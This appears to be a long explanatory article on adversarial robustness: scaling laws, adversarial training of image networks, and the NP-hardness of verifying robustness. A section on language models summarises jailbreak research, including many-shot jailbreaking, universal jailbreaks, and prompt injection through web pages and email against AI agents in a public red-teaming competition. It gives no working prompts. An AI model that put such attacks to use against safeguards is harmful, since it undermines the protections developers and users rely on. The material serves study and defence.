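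Bubeck and Sellke also assumed that the weights are not enormous. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this assumption for two-layer networks with ReLUs or other piecewise-linear activation functions. A network with m hidden units that fits n noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the general law, since a two-layer network has about d weights per hidden unit. With three layers, the law does need a limit on the size of the weights. Peter relaxed other assumptions and showed that the same rate holds for some distributions with heavier tails and for inputs that each depend on the one before.

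The law has limited implications for security. It covers only models that fit noise, so a small model that doesn't fit it can be very smooth. The Lipschitz constant measures a model's steepest slope anywhere, including far from any real input, so a model with a large constant may still be robust on real inputs. The law also sets only a minimum number of parameters for smoothness, so having nd parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth model.

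A classifier's output is a category, and multiplying its score by ten changes the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore used the average l2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, which they call class stability. They considered classifiers that fit their training labels better than any classifier of their type could fit new data. Under isoperimetry and some mild conditions, the average distance for such a classifier is at most about

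√(p/(nd)),

apart from constants, when p is at least n. With p equal to n, this is 1/√d, or 0.036 for the digits if the images have length 1. To keep the distance from shrinking as d grows, p again has to be about nd. In their own experiments, wider networks did tend to have a larger average distance.

Von Berg and colleagues point out that the relevant d may be the number of directions in which real inputs vary, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. If the digits varied in only 20 directions, nd would be 1.2 million instead of 47 million. They also ask whether laws of this kind fail in practice when inputs vary in few directions.

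A smooth fit to the training data doesn't ensure robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model with Lipschitz constant L and a mean squared training error of R has an error of at most (√R + Lε)² on the same examples under an l2 attack with budget ε. If R is 0.01, L is 1 and ε is 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.04. But with a noise level σ² of 0.25, no model can have an average error below 0.25 on new data. A large model that has smoothly memorised noise can therefore look much more robust on its training set than it is on new data.

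In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) extended the link between size and robustness to in-context learning, in which a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. They analysed regression tasks on a one-layer transformer, a simplified form of the network behind large language models. An adversary who shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ increases the error by at most about ρ√(d/m) + ρ²/√N, ignoring constants, where m is the size of each attention head (a component that relates parts of the prompt to each other) and N is the number of examples. If the tolerable increase in error is fixed, the shift the model can withstand grows at least in proportion to √m, so quadrupling m at least doubles it.

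In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerated shift grew as m to the power of 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters gave qualitative support, but only for models capable of in-context learning. This adversary changes the tasks the model faces instead of making a small change to one input, so the result isn't direct evidence about adversarial examples.

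### When extra parameters hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, found that size had the opposite effect in a two-layer network with a random, fixed first layer. They used adversarial training on the second layer, with data that followed a linear rule plus noise. With almost no attack, the error on new data was lowest with as many parameters as possible. Under a strong attack, more parameters generally raised the error.

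With an l2 attack budget of 1, the network's error first rose as it gained parameters, then fell, but never below the error of a predictor that always answers zero. This budget is severe because it lets the attacker change the true answer by as much as it typically varies. Adding parameters could also increase error under a weaker attack. In one setting with a budget of 0.1 and at least 100 training examples per input dimension, error rose steadily with the number of parameters.

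This doesn't contradict the law of robustness. The law concerns models that fit noisy training data, and Hassani and Javanmard question why a robust model should do that. A smaller network that doesn't fit every training example can have a small Lipschitz constant. The true rule in their setting is also linear, so the network doesn't need the extra hidden units to represent it.

Noise isn't necessary for this kind of harm. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, studied linear regression with more input values than training examples. The attacker could move an input only in directions that leave the true answer unchanged. Let P be the squared error in the model's weight along the true direction, and O the sum of its squared weights in all other directions. The ordinary error is P + O, while the error under an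 l2 attack with budget ε is

P + (1 + ε²)O + ε√(8O(P + O)/π).

Suppose the correct weight along the true direction is 1, and a model that fits its training data exactly has a weight of 0.5 there and 0.5 in an irrelevant direction. P and O are then both 0.25. The ordinary error is 0.50, and with ε = 0.4 the error under attack is 0.77. Shrinking both weights to 0.4 raises the ordinary error to 0.52 but lowers the error under attack to 0.73. The model now fits its training data less well, but the attacker has less irrelevant weight to exploit.

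A penalty on large weights has a similar effect. Donhauser and colleagues proved that some penalty improves robustness even without noise, and that the best penalty gets stronger as the number of parameters per example grows. They found the same for linear classifiers trained adversarially, and stopping training early also helped. The regularised models keep all their parameters, so the damage here comes from fitting the data exactly with a particular method. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) notes that these results don't rule out a different exact fit with better robustness.

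According to the same paper, some methods that fit every training point achieve the best possible ordinary accuracy, so the open question is whether any of them can also be robust.

### Whether training finds the robust model

In Allen-Zhu and Li's sparse-feature task, a two-layer ReLU network can represent a robust solution, but they proved that ordinary training doesn't find it. Even with weight decay and unlimited training data, gradient descent produces a network with almost perfect accuracy on unaltered inputs and almost none under a small attack. This failure can't be caused by overfitting or a lack of capacity.

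The network is vulnerable because many hidden units that pick out one feature strongly also acquire a trace of all the others. Each trace has a relative size of about k/d, which is 25/10,000, or 0.0025, in the earlier example. An ordinary input contains only 25 features, so the traces barely affect the score and training does not remove them. But an attacker can change all 10,000 features slightly in the matching direction, which makes the traces add up. Gradient descent keeps strengthening the traces because this direction is always slightly correlated with the label. The direction comes from the labelling rule, not the random starting weights, so the same attack also works on separately trained networks.

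Adversarial training removes the traces with only slight changes to the ordinary network's weights. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network withstands almost every l2 attack of size up to nearly 1/√k. The proof applies to their simplified data and to a training procedure in which they raised the ReLU thresholds by hand.

Whether extra parameters help also depends on the model's design. Peter describes work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) on two kinds of model that learn by reweighting fixed features. Random-features models stayed fragile however many parameters they had, while certain neural tangent kernels became robust at about nd parameters, which is consistent with the law. Nakkiran also cites an example by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn of a task for which no algorithm can learn a robust classifier in a reasonable time, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

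For real networks, it remains unclear whether gradient descent tends to favour classifiers whose boundaries lie far from the data. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments on CIFAR-10, changing the training method made the same architecture much more robust. A ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, had over 80% accuracy after ordinary training but 0% under an l2 attack. After adversarial training, it had over 65% accuracy without an attack and over 42% under attack, although most of its hidden units still had similar weights.

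## Do larger networks resist attack better in practice?

Larger networks resist attack better if their designers train them to. Among image classifiers trained by the same method, a sevenfold increase in parameters has typically added two to four percentage points of robust accuracy, and better training data has often added more. Without training to resist attack, larger networks have been little more robust than smaller ones. Studies of language models also find that size alone predicts robustness poorly.

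### The min-max objective

A linear model's worst change has a formula, but a deep network's doesn't, so adversarial training has to search for it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one problem inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no value of δ larger than ε.

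Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss (the inner maximum), and the designer chooses θ to minimize the resulting loss (the outer minimum). At each training step, the multi-step attack PGD searches for a change to each image in a small batch that raises the loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images.

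This works only if PGD finds changes close to the worst ones. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different changes, but with similar losses and no extreme outliers. A rare and much worse change could still exist, though an attacker who relies on gradients would probably struggle to find it.

They also argued that a robust boundary has to be more complicated than an accurate one. Suppose class A has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B has one at (2, 1). A horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.8, a robust classifier has to label a whole square around each point correctly. The squares don't overlap, but no straight line separates the A squares from the B square. Any line with both A squares on one side also has the space between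 them on that side, and part of the B square lies in that space, so the boundary has to bend around B.

Mądry and colleagues trained a series of networks on handwritten digits, doubling the width each time. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. Small networks could learn the digits through ordinary training, but when trained against PGD attacks with ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label.

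A model that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no change to the image can raise it. If every more useful function that the network can represent has a higher loss under attack, the network minimizes its training loss by ignoring the image.

Larger networks avoided this, and their loss under attack kept falling as they grew. A network 16 times as wide as the smallest classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried that used full knowledge of the model. With ordinary training, the same design reached 99.2% on unaltered digits, but the single-step attack FGSM cut this to 6.4%.

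Extra capacity didn't make up for a weak attack during training. At large budgets, networks trained on FGSM images learned to handle those images but had no resistance to PGD. On CIFAR-10, the best network trained against PGD reached only 45.8% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03 per colour value). Mądry and colleagues expected larger networks to improve on that.

### How much size adds

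Larger networks did resist attack better, but the gains were modest. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained twelve sizes of Wide ResNet, an image network whose depth and width can be set separately. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, first with the standard training images alone and then with 500,000 extra ones. It gives width as a multiple of the standard ResNet's width.

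| Layers | Width 10 | Width 15 | Width 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.8%, 58.4% | 51.8%, 59.8% | 51.8%, 59.9% |
| 34 | 51.2%, 58.5% | 51.1%, 59.6% | 52.9%, 60.9% |
| 40 | 51.9%, 59.5% | 52.2%, 60.4% | 53.2%, 61.0% |
| 46 | 52.0%, 59.4% | 52.7%, 60.6% | 53.2%, 61.1% |

The largest network has about seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and its robust accuracy is 2.4 points higher without the extra images and 2.7 points higher with them. Adding the extra images raised the smallest network's robust accuracy by 7.6 points. Some of the differences in the table are too small to mean much, since ten repeated runs of the smallest network varied by about a quarter of a point.

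Better training methods also mattered more than size. Gowal and colleagues averaged the network's weights over training, replaced the ReLU with a smoother function and used a different loss, among other changes. With these changes and the extra images, a network of the smallest size reached 62.8%, higher than any network in the table. Regularisation mattered too, since removing the penalty on large weights lowered the score by about five points when there were no extra images.

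RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests published models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, includes other comparisons of different-sized networks trained by the same team. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an 18-layer network trained with a million synthetic images classified 56.7% of test images correctly under attack. A Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width 10 reached 60.7%, and one with 70 layers and width 16 reached 64.2%. Increasing the depth from 70 layers to 106 added only 0.4 points.

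These results support the claim that robustness needs capacity, but they don't show how much of the remaining error comes from too little capacity. The law of robustness doesn't show this either, because it gives only a minimum network size.

### Width and depth

Two networks with similar numbers of parameters can differ in robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, a network with 46 layers and width 15 took about as long to train as one with 28 layers and width 20. The deeper network was 1.0 point more robust without the extra images and 0.7 points more robust with them.

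Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, explained why widening a network can fail to make it more robust. To count as robust on an image, a model must classify the original correctly and keep the same answer under attack. They called the second property perturbation stability. Wider networks were more accurate on ordinary images but less stable, so they could have lower robust accuracy.

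Their experiments used a training method called TRADES, whose loss has the form

ordinary loss + λ × (largest change in the output that an attacker can cause).

The number λ sets how much stability counts. Wu and colleagues found that a value chosen for a narrow network is too small for a wide one, and that raising λ with width recovers the benefit of the extra capacity. Comparing networks at the same settings can therefore understate the benefit of width. This may partly explain why some steps in the table above show no gain, although those networks were trained with a different loss.

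In *Robustness in Deep Learning: The Good (Width), the Bad (Depth), and the Ugly (Initialization)*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) proved that extra width harms robustness when a network has too few parameters to fit its data and helps when it has more than enough. The effect of depth depended on how large the random starting weights were and how far training moved them. Depth helped with one common choice of starting weights, as long as the weights stayed close to where they began, but hurt with two other choices.

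These proofs concern average robustness, meaning how much the output changes under a typical small change to the input. An attacker looks for the worst change, which can have a much larger effect, so the proofs don't contradict the advantage that Gowal and colleagues found for deeper networks under attack. They suggest that no general rule favours depth or width.

### Spending compute on size or on data

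Adversarial training is expensive because the attack search repeats at every step. With the usual ten-step search, each step costs about nine times as much as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more training images. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the formula

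loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.

When the synthetic images were good, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power of 0.52. With 100 times the compute, the best network would therefore be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images. When the images were poor, putting more of the compute into network size worked better, because additional images helped less.

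By this calculation, the previous record-holder on CIFAR-10, which had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.6%. So a larger network can be less robust than a smaller one trained with the same amount of computation.

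They then trained a 94-layer network of width 16 on 500 million image samples and reached 73.7%, which is still the best result for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. The network only sorts tiny photographs into ten classes, but training it took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a few per cent of their estimate for a language model with 7 billion parameters. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.3% for a modified version of this network, but RobustBench reports that a stronger attack lowers it to 73.1%.

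The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. This estimate is a long extrapolation, since it is hundreds of millions of times the compute used to set the record. But even if it is off by a large factor, reaching 90% with the same method would still take far more compute than is practical.

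Part of the remaining gap may come from the test. Three members of the research team judged the 2,629 altered test images that the record network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other altered images correctly, the three judges' average accuracy across the full test would be about 90%, close to the level at which the formula predicts networks will stop improving. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team decided that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. Some were ambiguous, and about 280 appeared to show a different class.

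Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. Three judges from one team are too few to estimate human performance precisely, but the study shows that a perturbation of up to 8/255 sometimes changes what a small image depicts, and a network that changes its answer on such an image hasn't really been fooled.

### A billion parameters on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a network with a billion parameters on about a billion images from the web. Earlier adversarially trained networks for ImageNet had at most about 200 million parameters. The new network reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It was trained only against l-infinity changes, but it also beat earlier models trained that way under l2 and l1 attacks, by about 14 and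 13 points.

To reduce the compute needed, they did most of the training on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels, with a one-step attack. A much shorter second stage used full-size images and a three-step attack. In a test on a smaller network, using the shrunken images cut the compute to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy would have been 39.3%.

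This is strong evidence that scaling up helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having more parameters, because the billion-parameter network was also trained on about a thousand times as many images as the standard ImageNet set. On CIFAR-10, extra data had helped more than extra size.

Bunzel found that, as of July 2026, RobustBench listed no model newer than 2024. The best ImageNet entry had a robust accuracy of 62.1%, because the leaderboard had not listed the billion-parameter network. On CIFAR-100, where models sort photographs of the same size as CIFAR-10's into 100 classes, the best entry reached only 44.8%.

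Making networks robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design was known, the robust versions were on average between 4 and 14 percentage points less accurate, depending on the test. The ten most robust networks for ImageNet averaged 77.9% on unaltered photographs, against 91.0% for the best ordinary network.

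Larger networks sacrifice somewhat less accuracy on unaltered images to gain robustness. Among the networks that Gowal and colleagues compared without extra training data, this accuracy rose from 84.9% for the smallest to 87.2% for the largest. Unlike a linear classifier with a heavy penalty on its weights, the larger network therefore didn't gain its robustness by giving up ordinary accuracy.

### Size without adversarial training

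Ordinary training gives even a large network almost no protection. An ordinarily trained Wide ResNet in RobustBench, with 28 layers and width 10, classifies 94.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly but none under attack. Adversarially trained networks of the same size have classified more than 67% correctly under attack.

In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, wider networks with ordinary training resisted single-step attacks somewhat better, especially when the attack could change the image only slightly. Stronger attacks remove most of this advantage. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model used as a component in other systems. The task was to find photographs of the same landmark in a collection, and the score was mean average precision, which is 100 if all the correct photographs are ranked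 first.

The attacker could change each colour value by up to 3/255. As a defence, Belousov and colleagues reduced each colour channel to three levels of brightness before the image reached the model. They used dithering, which spreads the rounding error from each pixel over its neighbours so that the picture still looks right from a distance. The table gives the scores without an attack and under the strongest of three attacks.

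| Parameters | No defence: clean | No defence: attacked | Dithered: clean | Dithered: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| 86 million | 88.2 | 0.9 | 85.2 | 82.8 |
| 300 million | 88.9 | 1.6 | 88.6 | 88.9 |

All three undefended models failed almost completely under attack. With dithering, the largest model did nearly as well under attack as it had without one, while the smallest lost about 12 points. Much of this difference existed before any attack, because dithering lowered the smallest model's score on clean images by 7.3 points and the largest's by only 0.3. Larger models probably cope better with the speckled patterns dithering leaves. Size therefore helped the model tolerate the defence, and the defence removed most of the attacker's changes.

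However, the attacker in this comparison didn't know about the dithering. When Belousov and colleagues tested an attacker that did, the smallest model's score fell from 72.0 to 67.6. They ran this test only on the smallest model, so the largest model's near-perfect result may also get worse against an attacker that knows about the defence.

### Language models

The effect of size is harder to isolate in language models. Attackers usually try to make these models break a rule, such as a ban on helping with a crime, rather than mislabel an image. Developers train the models to follow such rules and often add separate filters that check inputs and outputs. The newest models tend to be larger and also have more safety training and better filters.

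Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied size more cleanly in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models from the same families, ranging from about ten million to more than ten billion parameters, on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to become robust, but each example took more compute, so smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of compute.

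Howe and colleagues also varied the attacker's compute and found that attack success rose smoothly with it, for models with and without adversarial training. In all the models studied, the attacker gained more from additional compute than the defender did. Given the trends, much larger adversarially trained models might eventually reverse this.

The attacker's ability matters too. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 500 pairings of attacking and target language models in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025). More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. On this evidence, a more capable model is safer against a fixed attacker, but the advantage shrinks as attackers gain access to better models. Capability isn't the same as size, and more capable targets may also have had better safety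 training.

The relationship was weaker among deployed systems tested in a public competition in 2025. The security company Gray Swan and its partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, invited people to attack 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them made an agent break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports only a limited correlation between an agent's robustness and its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used to answer.

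The agents came from several developers with different safety methods, so the competition can't show how enlarging a model while changing nothing else would affect its robustness. It does show that a buyer can't infer an agent's robustness from its size.

### Safety training and filters

The effect of filters is easier to measure because a developer can add them without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports an automated test in which attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The model had the same number of parameters in both cases, so size can't explain the difference.

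The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. For requests about biological misuse, finding one took them about 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than 7 hours with the later one. They still found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

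The institute attributed such differences largely to the effort developers put into safeguards, and protection was often much weaker for other kinds of request. This uneven pattern fits targeted training and filters better than it fits size, because if size were the main cause, a larger model should resist attack better on every kind of request.

The results on images are similar. A larger image network has more capacity for a robust solution, and a larger language model can learn from fewer examples to resist attacks, but in both cases developers have to train for robustness. An attacker also has to get past any filters around the model, so a small model behind a good filter can be harder to misuse than a large model without one.

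### New abilities and new inputs

Scale can also make a model easier to fool by giving it abilities that a smaller model lacks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that a model's general abilities can extend to kinds of input that its safety training never covered. A more capable model may understand a harmful instruction that a weaker model couldn't, but fail to apply its safety rules to it. On this view, enlarging a model won't fix this weakness unless its safety training grows to match its abilities.

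In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that became practical only when models could read very long inputs. Its success rose predictably with the length of the prompt, and larger models tended to be more susceptible because they learned faster from the examples in it. Zhang and colleagues had found that the same ability helped larger models cope with shifts in their tasks. It seems to make a model more or less robust depending on who supplies the examples.

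Tools also expose agents to attack, because an agent that reads web pages or email may encounter instructions that strangers wrote to mislead it. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks through such outside material succeeded more often than attacks in the user's messages. This risk comes from the agent's access to outside text, so a small model with the same access would face it too.

Vision is the best-measured case. Belousov and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about pictures. They altered only the pictures, by at most 3/255 per colour value, and aimed the changes at the part of the model that processes images. Accuracy fell from 95.9% to 71.0% on yes-or-no questions and from 77.1% to 32.7% on open-ended questions.

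## How hard is it to prove that no small change will fool a model?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Ruling out every attack requires a proof that covers the infinitely many changes within the allowed size. Such a proof is easy to find for a linear classifier. For a ReLU network, no known method is fast in every case, and none can exist if a standard assumption in computer science holds.

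### What a verifier has to establish

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines verification as checking whether a property holds for a network and giving a provable guarantee with the answer. The property that matters here is local robustness. Let x be an input, y its correct class and ε the perturbation budget. A model is robust at x if it gives class y to every input within distance ε of x (Wurm, 2024, *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*). The property is local because it concerns only inputs near x.

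A verifier therefore checks whether the model puts any input within ε of x in a different class from x. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this check can also be used to find the size of the smallest change that fools the model. If the model is robust at ε = 0.1 but not at 0.2, the next check is at 0.15, and ten such halvings narrow the answer to within 0.0001.

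An attack gives an upper bound on this smallest change, and a verifier gives a lower bound. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.08 and a verifier proves robustness at 0.05, the smallest change is larger than 0.05 and at most 0.08. A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete one always reaches an answer given enough time. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown", but it can be much faster. Most of the theorems below concern verifiers that are both sound and complete.

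### Models that are easy to check

If each input feature can change by at most ε (an l-infinity budget), the worst change lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the vector of weights. The classifier is therefore robust at x exactly when its margin there is larger than ε‖w‖₁. Checking this takes one pass through the weights, so the time needed is proportional to the number of features. With ten classes, the verifier runs the check nine times, once for each rival class, using the difference between the correct class's weights and the rival's.

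Depth alone doesn't make the problem harder. Wurm considered networks in which every unit outputs its weighted sum unchanged, and proved that a verifier can check them in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. The proof covers l-infinity and l1 budgets. A weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum, so such a network is equivalent to one linear model, however many layers it has.

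A single decision tree is nonlinear but still easy to check. Chen and colleagues describe each leaf as a box, the set of inputs that end up there. Suppose a malware detector first tests x₁ and labels a file harmful if x₁ is above 0.5. Otherwise, it tests x₂ and labels the file harmful if x₂ is above 0.3 and harmless if not. It labels a file at (0.4, 0.1) harmless. To reach a harmful leaf, an attacker must raise x₁ by just over 0.1 or x₂ by just over 0.2. The tree is therefore robust at this file for an l-infinity budget of 0.1, but not for any larger one. Checking a tree with a thousand leaves takes at most a thousand such comparisons.

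### Many trees together

An attacker trying to fool a random forest or another ensemble of decision trees must find a single input that sends enough trees to the wrong leaves at once, but a change that helps with one tree may undo the effect on another. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that finding such an input is as hard as solving 3-SAT, a well-known logic puzzle.

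A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each made of three literals joined by "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values to the variables makes every clause true. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that is quick to check. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is itself in NP, such as 3-SAT, is called NP-complete. If P and NP are different, as computer scientists generally assume, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

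Kantchelian and colleagues turn a formula with m clauses into an ensemble of m small trees. Each tree tests the three variables in its clause and treats any input above 0.5 as true. The one leaf reached when the clause is false has the value −m, and every other leaf has the value 1. If all the clauses are true, the trees add up to m. If even one is false, the total is at most −m + (m − 1), or −1. The ensemble can therefore give a positive score only if some assignment of the variables makes the whole formula true, so a fast way to find an input with a positive score would be a fast way to solve 3-SAT. The argument puts no limit on the size of the change, so it applies whichever norm is used to measure it.

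Chen and colleagues worked out which ensembles avoid this difficulty. Their verifier picks one leaf from each tree and checks whether any input within the budget reaches all of them, which requires the leaves' boxes to overlap. If every pair of boxes overlaps, they all share a common region, so checking pairs is enough. For K trees with at most n leaves each and d input values, exact verification takes time of order n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. For 100 trees with 8 leaves each and only two inputs, the second expression is about 2.6 million. For 784 pixels, both expressions are far too large for any computer to handle. The problem is therefore manageable when either the number of trees or the number of inputs is small and fixed.

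Designers can also build models to be easier to verify. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) describes a restricted type of ensemble, called large-spread, for which verification time grows only slightly faster than the ensemble's size.

### A logic puzzle made of ReLUs

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out a similar argument for ReLU networks. They build a network from small parts that imitate logic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause with literals a, b and c, the part computes

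1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)).

If all three literals are 0, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If exactly one is 1, the result is 1 − 0 = 1. If two or three are 1, the number inside the ReLU is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the result is still 1. The negation of x is 1 − x, which needs no ReLU. A last unit adds up the clause results, and its output equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

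In the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)", if a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0, the literals in each clause add up to 1, so both clauses give 1 and the output is 2. If a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the first clause still gives 1, but the literals in the second are all 0, so it gives 0 and the output is 1.

The inputs of a network can take any value between 0 and 1, however, and this would ruin the argument. If every input is ½, the literals in every clause add up to 1.5, every clause gives 1, and any formula at all appears to have a solution. The network therefore needs another part that forces each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues proposed

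max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small number ε, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 could meet this requirement. But at x = ½ both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found this mistake and replaced the part with

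max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLUs together give the distance between x and ½, so for x from 0 to 1, the result is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The repaired network meets all its requirements exactly when the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues also corrected the construction in a later version of their paper, and the theorem was never in doubt.

Katz and colleagues stated their theorem for any linear conditions on a network's inputs and outputs, but a variant by Sälzer and Lange applies directly to local robustness. The network in this variant has a single output, which adds up the distances of the n inputs from ½ and subtracts 1 for every false clause, or a fraction of 1 if the inputs are between 0 and 1. The output can reach n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A classifier can then report class A when the output is below n/2 and class B otherwise.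 A uniformly grey image, with every pixel at ½, is in class A because its output is 0. With an l-infinity budget of ½, an attacker can turn it into class B exactly when the formula has a solution. Rescaling the first layer's weights gives the same problem for a smaller budget.

Wurm's 2024 paper proves the corresponding theorem for robustness itself, that deciding whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input, under an l-infinity budget, is co-NP-complete. This means that the quickly checkable evidence supports a "no" answer, rather than a "yes" answer as in an NP-complete problem. An adversarial example is enough to show that a network is not robust, but there may be no comparably short proof that it is.

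### Up to 2ᵏ cases

The difficulty comes from not knowing which ReLUs are on. If a verifier assumes that a ReLU is on, it can replace max(0, z) with z and add the condition z ≥ 0. If it assumes that the ReLU is off, it uses 0 and the condition z ≤ 0. Once every ReLU has a setting, the network is linear, and the question becomes a linear program, a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. But k neurons that may be on or off have up to 2ᵏ combinations of settings, which is 1,048,576 for k = 20.

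Only neurons that can switch within the budget count towards k. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, 2018) sort neurons into those that stay on for every permitted change, those that stay off, and those that could do either. The two-input email filter described earlier has one ReLU for x₁ − x₂ and one for x₂ − x₁. At the email (0.8, 0.2) with an l-infinity budget of 0.1, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.8. One ReLU is always on and the other always off, so the filter is exactly linear within the budget, and one calculation shows whether any permitted change can fool it. With a budget of 0.4, and inputs that must stay between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ can be anywhere from −0.2 to 1. Both ReLUs can now switch, which gives four combinations of on and off, although both can't be on at once.

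A large network can be easier to verify near an input than a small one if it has fewer undecided neurons there. The budget for changing the input matters as much as the network's size, because a larger budget leaves more neurons undecided. Sälzer and Lange proved that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

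The table shows how hard exact verification is for each type of model. The results for trees and networks assume an l-infinity budget, and "NP-complete" describes the problem of deciding whether an adversarial example exists.

| Model | Worst-case cost of an exact answer | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Proportional to the number of inputs | Direct calculation |
| Deep network with no nonlinear function | Polynomial time | Wurm |
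| Single decision tree | Proportional to the size of the tree | Chen and colleagues |
| Tree ensemble with a fixed number of trees or inputs | Polynomial time | Chen and colleagues |
| Tree ensemble in general | NP-complete | Kantchelian and colleagues |
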